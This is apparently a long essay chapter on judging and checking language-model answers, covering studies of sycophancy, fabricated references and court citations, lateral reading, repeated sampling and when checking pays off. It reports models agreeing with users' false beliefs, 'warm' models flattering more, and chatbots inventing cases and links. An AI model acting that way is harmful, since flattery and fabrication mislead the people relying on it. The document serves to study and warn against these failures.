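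A model can therefore argue clearly for a right answer or a wrong one, so the presence of an argument is little evidence that the answer is right. The argument may still help a reader who can check one of its steps. This makes "how do you know?" a less useful question to ask a model than a friend, who will name his source or admit that he has none. A model may answer with something that only resembles an account of where its answer came from.

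Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied easier material, general knowledge questions, in *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025). According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on a model's answers whether or not they were correct, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when there were inconsistencies. Both gave readers a way to test the answer, which a smooth explanation doesn't.

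A user can ask a model a follow-up question to get the best case against its own answer. Palod and colleagues' results only weakly support this approach, and it has a drawback, because a model can also argue well against a correct answer. Participants who saw both sides accepted fewer right answers than those who saw the reasoning trace.

### Answers that lean towards the asker

Unlike wording and explanations, which affect how an answer looks, sycophancy changes its content. Suppose a model would be right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions without hearing the user's opinion. When the user gives her opinion, the model automatically agrees half the time and otherwise answers as it would have anyway. Of 100 true opinions, it will agree with 90 (the 50 it agrees with automatically and 80% of the rest). Of 100 false ones, it will agree with 60.

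If the user started at 50%, the model's agreement should raise her confidence to 60%. Without the flattery, it would have raised it to 80%. The flattery doesn't make the model's disagreement any weaker as evidence. The model disputes ten of the true opinions and 40 of the false ones, so an opinion it disputes still has an 80% chance of being false. She should therefore give more weight to such a model's disagreement than to its agreement.

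Developers can make this worse by making a model friendlier. In research described in the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. They evaluated more than 400,000 responses, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. The warm models were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. For example, if an original model agreed with 20 false beliefs in 100, its warm version would agree with about 28.

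The warm models also made more errors in general. The university reports an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as medical advice and correcting conspiracy theories. DESIblitz reports an average increase of 7.43 points, on original error rates of 4% to 35%, so the larger figures presumably come from the tasks with the worst results. When asked whether the moon landings were real, one original model answered yes and cited "overwhelming" evidence, while its warm version answered that there were many differing opinions. Accuracy fell most when users said they were sad or showed other emotion. People are likely to want comfort from a model at such moments, and may also have a decision to make.

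Models sometimes disagree with users. Researchers at the Technical University of Würzburg-Schweinfurt wrote 192 questions in which someone describes his own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks whether he is right. The models objected in nine cases out of ten, according to *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* from the Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ Новини. In one question, a man tells his parents about his brother's risky investments and his sister's impulsive spending, and asks whether it isn't natural for them to come to trust his judgement more. Alibaba's model Qwen called this healthy and mature, while Claude pointed out several warning signs.

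Some of the models sided with the user mainly in moral grey areas, such as whether to tell a partner white lies to avoid a quarrel. People most need a second opinion in these cases because the right answer is less obvious. The test used single questions, whereas most people have longer conversations, and the models were at least a year old. But newer models still have the problem. БНТ Новини notes that in Google's own tests, its latest Gemini model fell short of the score the company considers well balanced.

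The same report cites a Stanford study in which people who discussed a conflict with an excessively flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise. They had treated the chatbot's agreement as a neutral person's judgement. A friend who hears only one side of a quarrel is biased too, but may know the other person and remember the last quarrel.

The easiest way to reduce sycophancy is to leave one's opinion out of the question. "Is this contract clause enforceable?" gives a sycophantic model less to agree with than "This clause can't be enforceable, can it?" A user who has already given her view can start a new conversation and ask as if she held the opposite view. If the model agrees with both versions, she learns nothing from either answer. Pasting in a model's answer as one's own can produce a less overconfident estimate of whether it is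 correct, but a sycophantic model may endorse the answer because it seems to be the user's. Presenting the answer as a third person's may avoid both the overconfidence and the flattery.

### Which signs are still worth something

Polish is no longer a useful sign of reliability when the source is a language model, and a ready explanation mostly isn't either. Detail is a less obvious case. Among people, truthful accounts tend to contain slightly more detail than lies, and a witness who invents many details risks contradicting herself or someone else. A model can add detail easily and without that risk.

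Each detail is also another chance to be wrong. An answer with ten separate details, each 95% likely to be right, has a 60% chance of containing no error. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in research on political persuasion, the chatbots that gave the most facts also gave the most misinformation. David Rand, who worked on the research, explains that a chatbot that has to give enough facts will eventually run out of good ones.

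References are details too, and they look like proof. In a test described in Machine Learning for Science (2026), researchers asked chatbots for ten scientific references on health questions. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts, and the errors included papers that didn't exist. Models that search the web invent fewer references, but a real reference may not support the sentence that cites it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that on research questions, Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, gave faulty references 38.6% of the time without web search and 7% with it. Its claims went beyond what the cited source supported 83.9% of the time without web search and 29.5% with it. With web search, a reader who checked only that the source existed would have missed most of the errors.

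A contradiction is still strong evidence of an error, whether a person or a model wrote the text. If a model writes that a politician was born in 1931 and graduated in 1948 at the age of 21, at least one of the three figures is wrong. Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence that an answer is true. Suppose that a model is right 80% of the time, and that 20% of its false answers contain a visible contradiction but only 1% of its true ones do. An answer with a contradiction then has about a 17% chance of being true, while an answer without one has about an 83% chance, up only slightly from 80%. Many false answers, particularly short ones, are consistent. Readers can give themselves more chances to find a contradiction by asking for the same fact in a different form, such as the politician's age in a given year.

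It also still counts against an answer if it contradicts something the reader firmly knows, as it did when ChatGPT credited the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis to Karl Popper. This test works best when she can explain how she knows. A nurse who has given a drug for years should trust her experience over a model's answer if the dose in it is ten times the usual one. Someone who finds the dose surprising because she half remembers an article is in the same position as the reader of the bad history book, and she should check the package leaflet before deciding whether she or the model is wrong.

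## Checking the claim against something else

A nurse who checks a model's dose against the package leaflet doesn't have to judge how sure the model sounded or how well it explained itself, because the leaflet gives the same dose whatever the model wrote. Other claims take more work to check. If a friend says he read in a guidebook that the museum opens on Mondays, the listener can open the guidebook. She can also check an independent source such as the museum's website, ask a neighbour who goes there often, or go on Monday and try the door. Each of these usually takes more effort than the one before, but some claims are quickest to test directly, such as a model's count of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

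### Following the citation

Opening a cited source takes little effort because the speaker has already said where to look. Language models often supply links, and a reader needs to check whether each linked page supports the answer and whether the page itself is credible. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) measures these separately, since an answer can accurately report an unreliable page or misreport a reliable one.

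In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluate more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or wrong attributions) affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, so the other three must have averaged about 17% if all four answered equally often.

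Some caution is reasonable because broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, and their own journalists did the marking. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish readership research organisation repeated the study and got similar results.

Opening the link would have exposed some of these errors but not others. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the study, describes an answer in which ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the European Union's enlargement goals for 2040. No such article exists, so a reader who clicked would have noticed at once. In another answer, ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope, although the page it cited correctly reported that he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. But when Copilot wrote that NATO had 30 members, it cited an outdated news story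 from 2023. A reader who followed that link might have become more confident in the false answer.

Links can be much less reliable than this for local news. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, spent a month asking seven chatbots every day for the five most important news events in Quebec, with a link to an article about each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026) reports that only 311 of the 839 links led to an actual article, and only 142, about 17% of all the links, led to one that fully supported the chatbot's summary. Roy's instructions required at least one link per event, which may have led the chatbots to supply links when they had found nothing suitable.

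Lawyers have an unusually strong reason to check references, because the judge and the other side may look them up. Even so, invented cases have kept appearing in court since the two American lawyers paid their fine in 2023. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide have involved AI-fabricated material. The figure comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, and most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. Earlier in 2026, the database held 1,600 examples from 35 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

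This count doesn't show how often models invent cases, because nobody knows how many AI-written filings contain no invented cases. It also misses many invented cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, points out that many go unnoticed and that judges don't mention all the ones they notice. Most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find in legal databases. Charlotin's database still had 17 American decisions from a single day in March.

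Most readers don't seem to open the links they get. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of the British public, done for a study by a publishers' association. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI-written summary above the results. These are people's own predictions, and publishers have an interest in the result because they lose readers when nobody clicks, so records of what people do are better evidence.

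In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose first answer was wrong half the time. Every first answer included working links, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened were ones the chatbot had linked to. However, each question also came with a web search button, so some of the people who ignored the links were checking in another way.

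### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers also tend to look elsewhere rather than study the page in front of them. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, compared ten fact-checkers with ten historians and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. Participants thought aloud while they evaluated live websites, and could go anywhere online. After a quick look at an unfamiliar site, the fact-checkers opened new browser tabs to find out what others said about it, and only then went back to read it. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. Most of the historians and students read vertically, staying on the site and judging it by what they found there.

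One task used two articles about bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and a leading journal. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Another task used minimumwage.com, a site that warned against raising American wages to Danish levels. The site called itself a project of a nonprofit research institute, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute.

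| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score for judging the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Score for judging the Academy's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time taken to find it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

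The times don't include people who never left the page or never found the firm. Every fact-checker considered the Academy more reliable, while half the historians wavered and 60% of the students preferred the College.

One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name. When he returned after 80 seconds, he noticed the advice that schools should not single out any group for protection. He realised that this was partly about gay pupils, which he said he would never have known from the article alone. Seven of the ten historians, though expert readers of documents, took the article's references as a sign that it was legitimate, so citations can reassure people who never open them.

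Lateral reading probably helps less in general than these results suggest. Fact-checkers do this work for a living, and Wineburg and McGrew chose websites that looked more neutral than they were. On an honest website, a vertical reader would often reach the right conclusion too. Knowing who paid for an article also doesn't settle whether it is true, since the restaurant industry could be right about Danish prices.

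The method can be taught, at least in person. *Lateral reading* (2021) cites several trials in which students from middle school to college got better at evaluating online material after lessons in fact-checkers' strategies. It also describes a trial of the lessons in an online college course.

Telling people to search is not enough. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online to evaluate news made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable results. One of Wineburg and McGrew's historians searched for minimumwage.com without quotation marks or an extra word such as "funding", and got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate.

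In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. This may be partly because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results. For example, one question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot's answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a group of species. Someone who searched in a hurry could easily have found pages about deadly mosquitoes and taken them as confirmation.

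Lateral reading works differently with a language model. A website usually has an owner with a consistent purpose, so learning who owns it helps a reader judge every page on it. Learning that OpenAI makes ChatGPT does little to help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The reader has to search for the claim itself or investigate the page the model cites.

### What a second opinion adds

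Suppose two people are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, they are both right on 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2). They agree on 68 questions and are right on 64 of those, or 94%.

Now suppose the second person copies the first on 50 of the 100 questions. On those 50, they always agree, and are right 40 times and wrong 10 times. On the other 50, they agree on 32 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Overall, they agree 84 times, and 72 of those shared answers are right.

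| How often the second source copies | Agreement in 100 questions | Right when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 68 | 94% |
| Half the time | 84 | 86% |
| Always | 100 | 80% |

Likelihood ratios give the same results. The first answer has a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. An independent second opinion that agrees also has a ratio of 4, and multiplying the two takes a listener from even odds to 16 to 1. Someone who copies half the time will endorse 90% of the first person's right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so that person's agreement has a ratio of only 1.5 and brings the odds to 6 to 1.

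As the table shows, the more the second source copies, the more often the two sources agree and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. A listener who doesn't know about the copying will therefore feel most reassured when the evidence is weakest. Disagreement remains just as informative, as it does with a sycophantic model. When the two sources give different answers, each answer has a 50% chance of being right, however often the second source copies at other times.

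Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers. With ten options and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time would be right in over 99% of the cases where they agreed. But if both sources say Paris whenever they don't know, their errors aren't spread out, and their agreement on Paris is much weaker evidence.

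People can miss the copying because the copies look different. Wineburg and McGrew describe a history textbook for ten-year-olds, *Our Virginia*, which claimed that thousands of African Americans fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. No evidence supports this. Jackson died in May 1863, and the Confederacy issued its only order on recruiting Black soldiers less than three weeks before Lee's surrender in 1865. The author had researched the book online, and her sources included the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans. A parent who saw the claim on such a website and then in a school textbook would have seemed to have two sources, one of them quite respectable.

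Asking another person takes more time than a search, but she can explain how she knows. It is best to ask her without mentioning the first answer, so that she doesn't simply go along with it, and then to ask where she learned hers. If the first answer came from ChatGPT, a colleague who has just asked ChatGPT isn't a second source, because she is only passing on its answer.

Asking a second language model is a quick alternative, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Developers train their models on much of the same text and, as Kalai and colleagues argue, under scoring systems that reward guessing. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. On questions where the rules differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom, several models presented rules from one part as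 if they applied everywhere. A user who checked one of these models against another could have found that they agreed.

For two models, the table's row with some copying is therefore a safer guide than the first row, though the overlap in their errors will vary with the subject. A user can roughly estimate this overlap by asking one model questions that the other got wrong. If it often gives the same wrong date or name when many other wrong answers were possible, its agreement is weak evidence that an answer on that subject is right.

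Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI tools were more accurate, which is surprising because the researchers had looked for questions that chatbots tend to get wrong. But participants chose whether to consult another tool, so those who did may also have been more careful in other ways. People who let a model do their checking may well get worse at doing it themselves. In a small study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news was authentic, with and without a chatbot's help. Their accuracy improved by 21% with its help, but their unassisted performance had fallen by 15.3% by the fourth week, particularly at detecting fake news.

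A reader's web search can also lead to the same pages that misled the model. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* describes growing concern that propagandists flood the web with material to influence what AI systems retrieve, and cites evidence that Russian disinformation has reached Western systems this way. Five websites that repeat a model's claim are weak confirmation if they all copied it from one place. A single original source, such as the text of a law or a museum's own page of opening hours, can be stronger confirmation.

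### Asking the same model again

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal how uncertain it is, because it usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. If it gives "1931" a 95% probability as a politician's year of birth, it will write "1931" nearly every time. If it divides the probability among a dozen years, the year will vary from answer to answer, but the style will be just as confident each time.

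A user can check whether a model's answer is stable by asking it the same question in, say, ten new conversations. They have to be new because a model may repeat an answer it gave earlier in the same conversation. She then groups the answers that mean the same thing, counting "1931" and "he was born in 1931" as one answer, and looks at the size of the largest group. If nine of the ten answers match, the model has a stable answer, but if no group contains more than three, it is probably guessing.

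Researchers can express the spread as a single number called *entropy*. If the groups contain shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of the answers, then

entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Ten matching answers have an entropy of 0, an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1, and ten different answers have an entropy of about 3.3.

Asking only twice is a weak test. A model that outputs 1931 six times in ten and 1932 the other four will give matching answers 52% of the time when asked twice, but only about 9% of the time when asked five times.

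Yazan and colleagues used this variability to prepare their experiment. They asked GPT-4.1 each of their six questions repeatedly until it had given both a right and a wrong answer. For the rest of the experiment, they lowered the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always picks the most probable word, so it tends to repeat itself even when it is very uncertain. Matching answers are then uninformative, and users of ordinary chatbots usually can't see what temperature the developer has set.

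A model can repeat a mistake even at a higher temperature. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It has learned the right answer to 70 and always gives it. On another 20, it guesses among so many possibilities that it is hardly ever right and hardly ever gives the same answer twice. On the last ten, it always repeats the same popular misconception. If the user asks each question twice and keeps only the matching answers, she is left with about 80, of which 70 are right, so her accuracy rises from 70% to about 88%. Asking more times won't raise it further, because the ten misconceptions will match every time. An independent source that didn't share them would catch those errors.

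In tests by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date for Kalai's birthday on each attempt, but its wrong counts of the Ds in its own name hardly varied. In Full Fact's daily tests, many answers were reliable, but a handful were clearly inconsistent. People who ask only once, on a day when the answer is wrong, have no way of noticing the inconsistency. The chatbots that ignored differences between the four UK nations could have given the same incomplete answer every day, in which case repeating the question would not have helped.

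Asking a model to correct its own work is riskier still. In a case described by The Straits Times, a law clerk in Louisiana found invented quotations in a brief that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that didn't appear in the earlier rulings or misrepresented them, and fined him $1,000. The lawyer could have caught all seven by looking up each ruling, because the text of a ruling doesn't depend on anything Claude wrote.

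### Testing the claim directly

A reader can test some claims without relying on anyone else's word. If a model gives 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, she can multiply them in under a minute, though finding them by hand would have taken much longer. She can try a spreadsheet formula from the model on figures whose total she already knows. These claims are within what Landes calls a person's epistemic reach. The test works equally well on a claim from a model or a friend, because the result doesn't depend on who made the claim or why.

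A successful test supports only what it covered. A formula that works for dates in March may fail on 29 February, so the reader should include cases where a mistake seems likely. Many claims can't be tested directly. Nobody can observe the signing of an eighteenth-century treaty, and it is dangerous to check a drug dose by taking it. For these claims, the reader has to rely on documents and other people, which again raises the problem of whether those sources are independent.

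### Whether a button helps

Since people seldom open links, developers could build checks into the chatbot itself. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 477 people, who thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

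The researchers varied whether the assistant's style was highly conversational or less so, and which of four levels of verification it offered. One group had no verification option, a second saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a third could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to click that button before continuing.

People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the *negative machine heuristic*, the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and don't notice emotions. A conversational style weakened this assumption, which normally makes people a little wary of a machine's advice. McVerry reports Sundar's additional point that such replies seem tailored to the user because they are so specific to her question.

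The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked it. The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes also requires no action from the user, so it may not reduce trust either. Some people who chose to click may already have been suspicious, in which case the button did not cause all of their doubt. The group that had to click provides better evidence because the researchers decided who would check.

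Every answer in this experiment was false, so any feature that made people more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. To find out whether the button helps people tell true answers from false ones, researchers would also need to include true answers and see whether people still believed them after checking.

An optional button may also miss the people who need it most. Yazan and colleagues found that people's decisions to verify depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked everything, even when the chatbot was right, and others never checked. People also agreed with more wrong answers when the chatbot was warm, greeting each question with "Amazing question!" and using emojis, than when it was neutral. A compulsory check would reach the people who never check, but it would also interrupt everyone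 else, even when the answer was obviously fine.

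## Deciding when to check and when to suspend judgement

Nobody can check everything a friend or a language model tells them, and some checks cost more than the errors they would prevent. A check is worth making if

chance of error × loss from acting on the error × share of errors the check catches > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes half an hour, which the listener values at $15, and catches 80% of errors. Her source is wrong 5% of the time, and acting on a false answer would cost her $2,000. Out of 100 such answers, five are false, and checking them all would catch four. The checks would save $8,000 and cost $1,500, so they are well worth making. If a false answer would cost only $100, the same checks would save just $400, and she would do better to skip them and accept an occasional loss.

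She can also work out the error rate above which a check pays for itself. With $2,000 at stake it is 15 / (2,000 × 0.8), or about 0.9%, and with $100 at stake it is about 19%. It therefore makes sense to check even a very good source before an expensive decision, and to accept a fairly poor source's claim without checking when little money is at stake. These thresholds are based on averages over many decisions, though, so someone who could not recover from losing $2,000 should check at lower error rates.

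A quicker check may be better when less is at stake. Suppose that opening the cited page costs $2 in time and catches half the errors. With a 5% error rate and $400 at stake, this quicker check saves $10 on average, for a net gain of $8, while the $15 check saves $16, for a net gain of $1. With $2,000 at stake, the $15 check is better, netting $65 compared with $48.

Software can make checking cheaper, but not as cheap as producing the text. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that some inexpensive models can write an article containing misinformation for about 0.1 cents, while fact-checking it with an AI agent costs over 20 cents. Even at that price, a check that caught 80% of errors would be worth running on a source with a 5% error rate whenever a false answer would cost more than $5.

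The formula ignores true answers that a check wrongly rejects. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a second AI model reviewed claims that an automated system had already judged. It confirmed 82.4% of the real hallucinations the system had caught and disputed 3.7% of a sample of claims the system had accepted. Suppose a check caught errors and wrongly rejected true answers at those rates. If 5% of answers were wrong, it would flag about four false answers and 3.5 true ones in every 100. If 1% were wrong, it would flag more than four true answers for every false one. *HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluates tools for detecting invented references, similarly concludes that checks by language models are useful mainly where errors are common or where a person reviews what the model flags.

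### Misjudging the error rate

The formula depends on the listener's estimate of the error rate. When a $15 check is available for a $2,000 decision, underestimating that rate can cost her much more than overestimating it. If she thinks a source is wrong 0.5% of the time when it is really wrong 5% of the time, she will expect the check to save only $8, so she will skip it and end up $65 worse off on average. If she makes the opposite mistake, she will pay $15 to save an average of $8 and end up $7 worse off.

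People can easily underestimate a source's error rate. For example, a user who checked only the odd-looking answers took a 20% error rate for 5%. With $200 at stake, a $15 check would save her $32 on average, but she might skip it because she would expect it to save only $8.

An average error rate can also mislead her. A model that is wrong 5% of the time overall might be wrong about 1% of capitals and 25% of birthdays. If each error would cost $2,000, checking a capital saves $16 on average and checking a birthday saves $400.

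### Why checking lapses

Checking becomes less rewarding as a source gets better. With a check that catches 80% of errors, someone using a source that is wrong 20% of the time will find an error about once in every six checks. If the source's error rate falls to 1%, she will find one in every 125, and she has about a 45% chance of checking 100 answers and finding nothing. Giving up at that point is reasonable if $100 is at stake, but if she later relies on the same source for a $20,000 decision, a check would still save her $160 on average.

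Someone who stops checking a source when it becomes more accurate can also cancel out the improvement. When the source was wrong 5% of the time and she caught 80% of its errors, she acted on one false answer in 100. If its error rate falls to 1% and she stops checking, she saves the effort of checking but still acts on one false answer in 100.

People who stop checking may also find it harder to start again. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating what AI produced and then relied on it more. One student had begun using AI for parts of a project that they had never programmed before. The AI changed so much at once that the student struggled to tell whether it was on the right track. Checking its work by then might have taken hours, rather than the minutes it would have taken at the start.

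### Leaving the question open

A listener who can't check an answer, or doesn't think it worth checking, can suspend judgement instead of believing or disbelieving it. If a friend says the museum is open on Mondays, disbelieving him means planning as if it were closed. Suspending judgement means treating the question as unsettled, perhaps by going on Tuesday instead. The listener can still think he is 70% likely to be right.

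Whether to act on an uncertain answer depends on what she could gain and lose. If doing nothing costs nothing, she should act only if her confidence is above

loss if the answer is false / (loss if it is false + gain if it is true)

Suppose someone would gain $500 by acting on a true answer and lose $2,000 by acting on a false one. She needs to be more than 80% confident in the answer to expect a gain from acting on it. At 75%, the answer is probably true, but acting on it would lose her $125 on average. Acting as if it were false could also be a mistake, so she should leave the question open.

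Suspending judgement makes most sense when waiting does little harm, especially if better evidence is on its way. It also suits the many questions that don't affect any decision, such as the date of a treaty that comes up at dinner. But waiting can have the same effect as a decision. A patient who does nothing because they can't tell whether a symptom is serious is acting as if it isn't.

### Following wrong advice

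Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over a single task, as people do with a calculator. In their three experiments, participants worked on seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test and could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

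In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. The second group consulted it on slightly more than half the problems and followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway, so accuracy is a better guide. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong, so access to bad advice lowered their accuracy by about 14 points. If good and bad advice were equally common, they would have averaged about 51%, slightly better than people working alone. But their confidence rose from 65% to 77%, a larger increase than in their accuracy, and it did not fall significantly among people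 who happened to get more wrong advice.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit on each problem made people less accurate but did not reliably change how well they distinguished good advice from bad. The change tested in the third experiment, with 450 people, had more effect. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

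| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice followed | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Problems right, correct advice available | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Problems right, wrong advice available | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Problems right, no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Payment and feedback led people to follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often, so they didn't simply become more suspicious. But they still did much worse when they had access to wrong advice than when they had no chatbot. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so their results don't show which of the two helped. Payment may have made people work harder, while feedback let them see that the chatbot made mistakes. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that feedback matters, because an adviser's record made no difference to people who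 got no feedback.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people answered correctly, but not whether they declined to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle a character drives, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got these questions wrong.

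In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. When the researchers repeated this with recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, people without the model answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 on a 0–100 scale when no money was at stake.

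Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the model would get wrong. If the model had been reliable, a fall in "I don't know" answers might only have shown that people were sensibly using a good source. Instead, they could show that people said "I don't know" less often even when the advice was worthless. People with the model also answered more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right alone.

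But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model couldn't answer. Someone whose usual chatbot is right about most things might reasonably feel 76% confident in its answer about a film. The study therefore shows that people didn't notice an unusual gap in the model's knowledge, but not that they were foolish to trust it. It also can't show how AI affects people's accuracy in general. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three failed the vehicle question but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether people are as quick to stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is usually right.

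Capraro told IBM Think that people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion. But the paper, which IBM Think notes has not yet been peer reviewed, did not include a human adviser in its experiments, and many participants probably had no opinion about the turtle to begin with. In Sah and colleagues' study, people without feedback moved 93% of the way towards a confident human adviser's opinion, so heavy reliance isn't limited to AI.

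Three of the experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they should have answered only when they were more than 50% confident. In the first of the three, these stakes did not significantly increase how often people declined. The researchers then reminded people of the stakes before every question. Those who could consult the model declined 8% of questions instead of 2%, and asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%.

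In the last experiment, the model's advice appeared automatically, as it now does above many search results. Money was at stake and people lost nothing by answering "I don't know", but those who saw the advice declined only 7% of the questions. They got 14% right and 79% wrong, and at those rates they would lose about 39 cents over six questions. People without the advice declined 39% and got 27% right, so they would lose about 4 cents.

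The sums were small, and larger stakes might have had more effect. Marcoccia and colleagues relate their results to research on *automation complacency*, in which people scrutinise an automated aid less as they come to trust it but rely on it less if someone holds them accountable for accuracy. The researchers didn't record whether participants looked anything up, so people who rejected the advice may have checked it or simply distrusted it.

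### How often people say they check

Surveys differ widely on how often people check AI answers, partly because their questions differ. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% of people said they always verify answers, compared with 17.4% in a survey of Americans described in *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*. Among Americans who use AI every day, it was 14%. Daily users may have become complacent, or they may ask more questions that aren't worth checking. Of all users, 46% said they checked the sources that AI tools cite.

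The security company F-Secure, which has an interest in people being careful online, reports similar habits in its *Consumer AI survey April 2026*. About 30% of users said they checked chatbot answers regularly, 35% sometimes, and 36% rarely or never. Yet nearly 90% said checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility.

KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI. Melbourne Business School led the study, which surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. These figures don't show how often people go without checking, because someone who skipped a check once could presumably give the same answer as someone who never checks.

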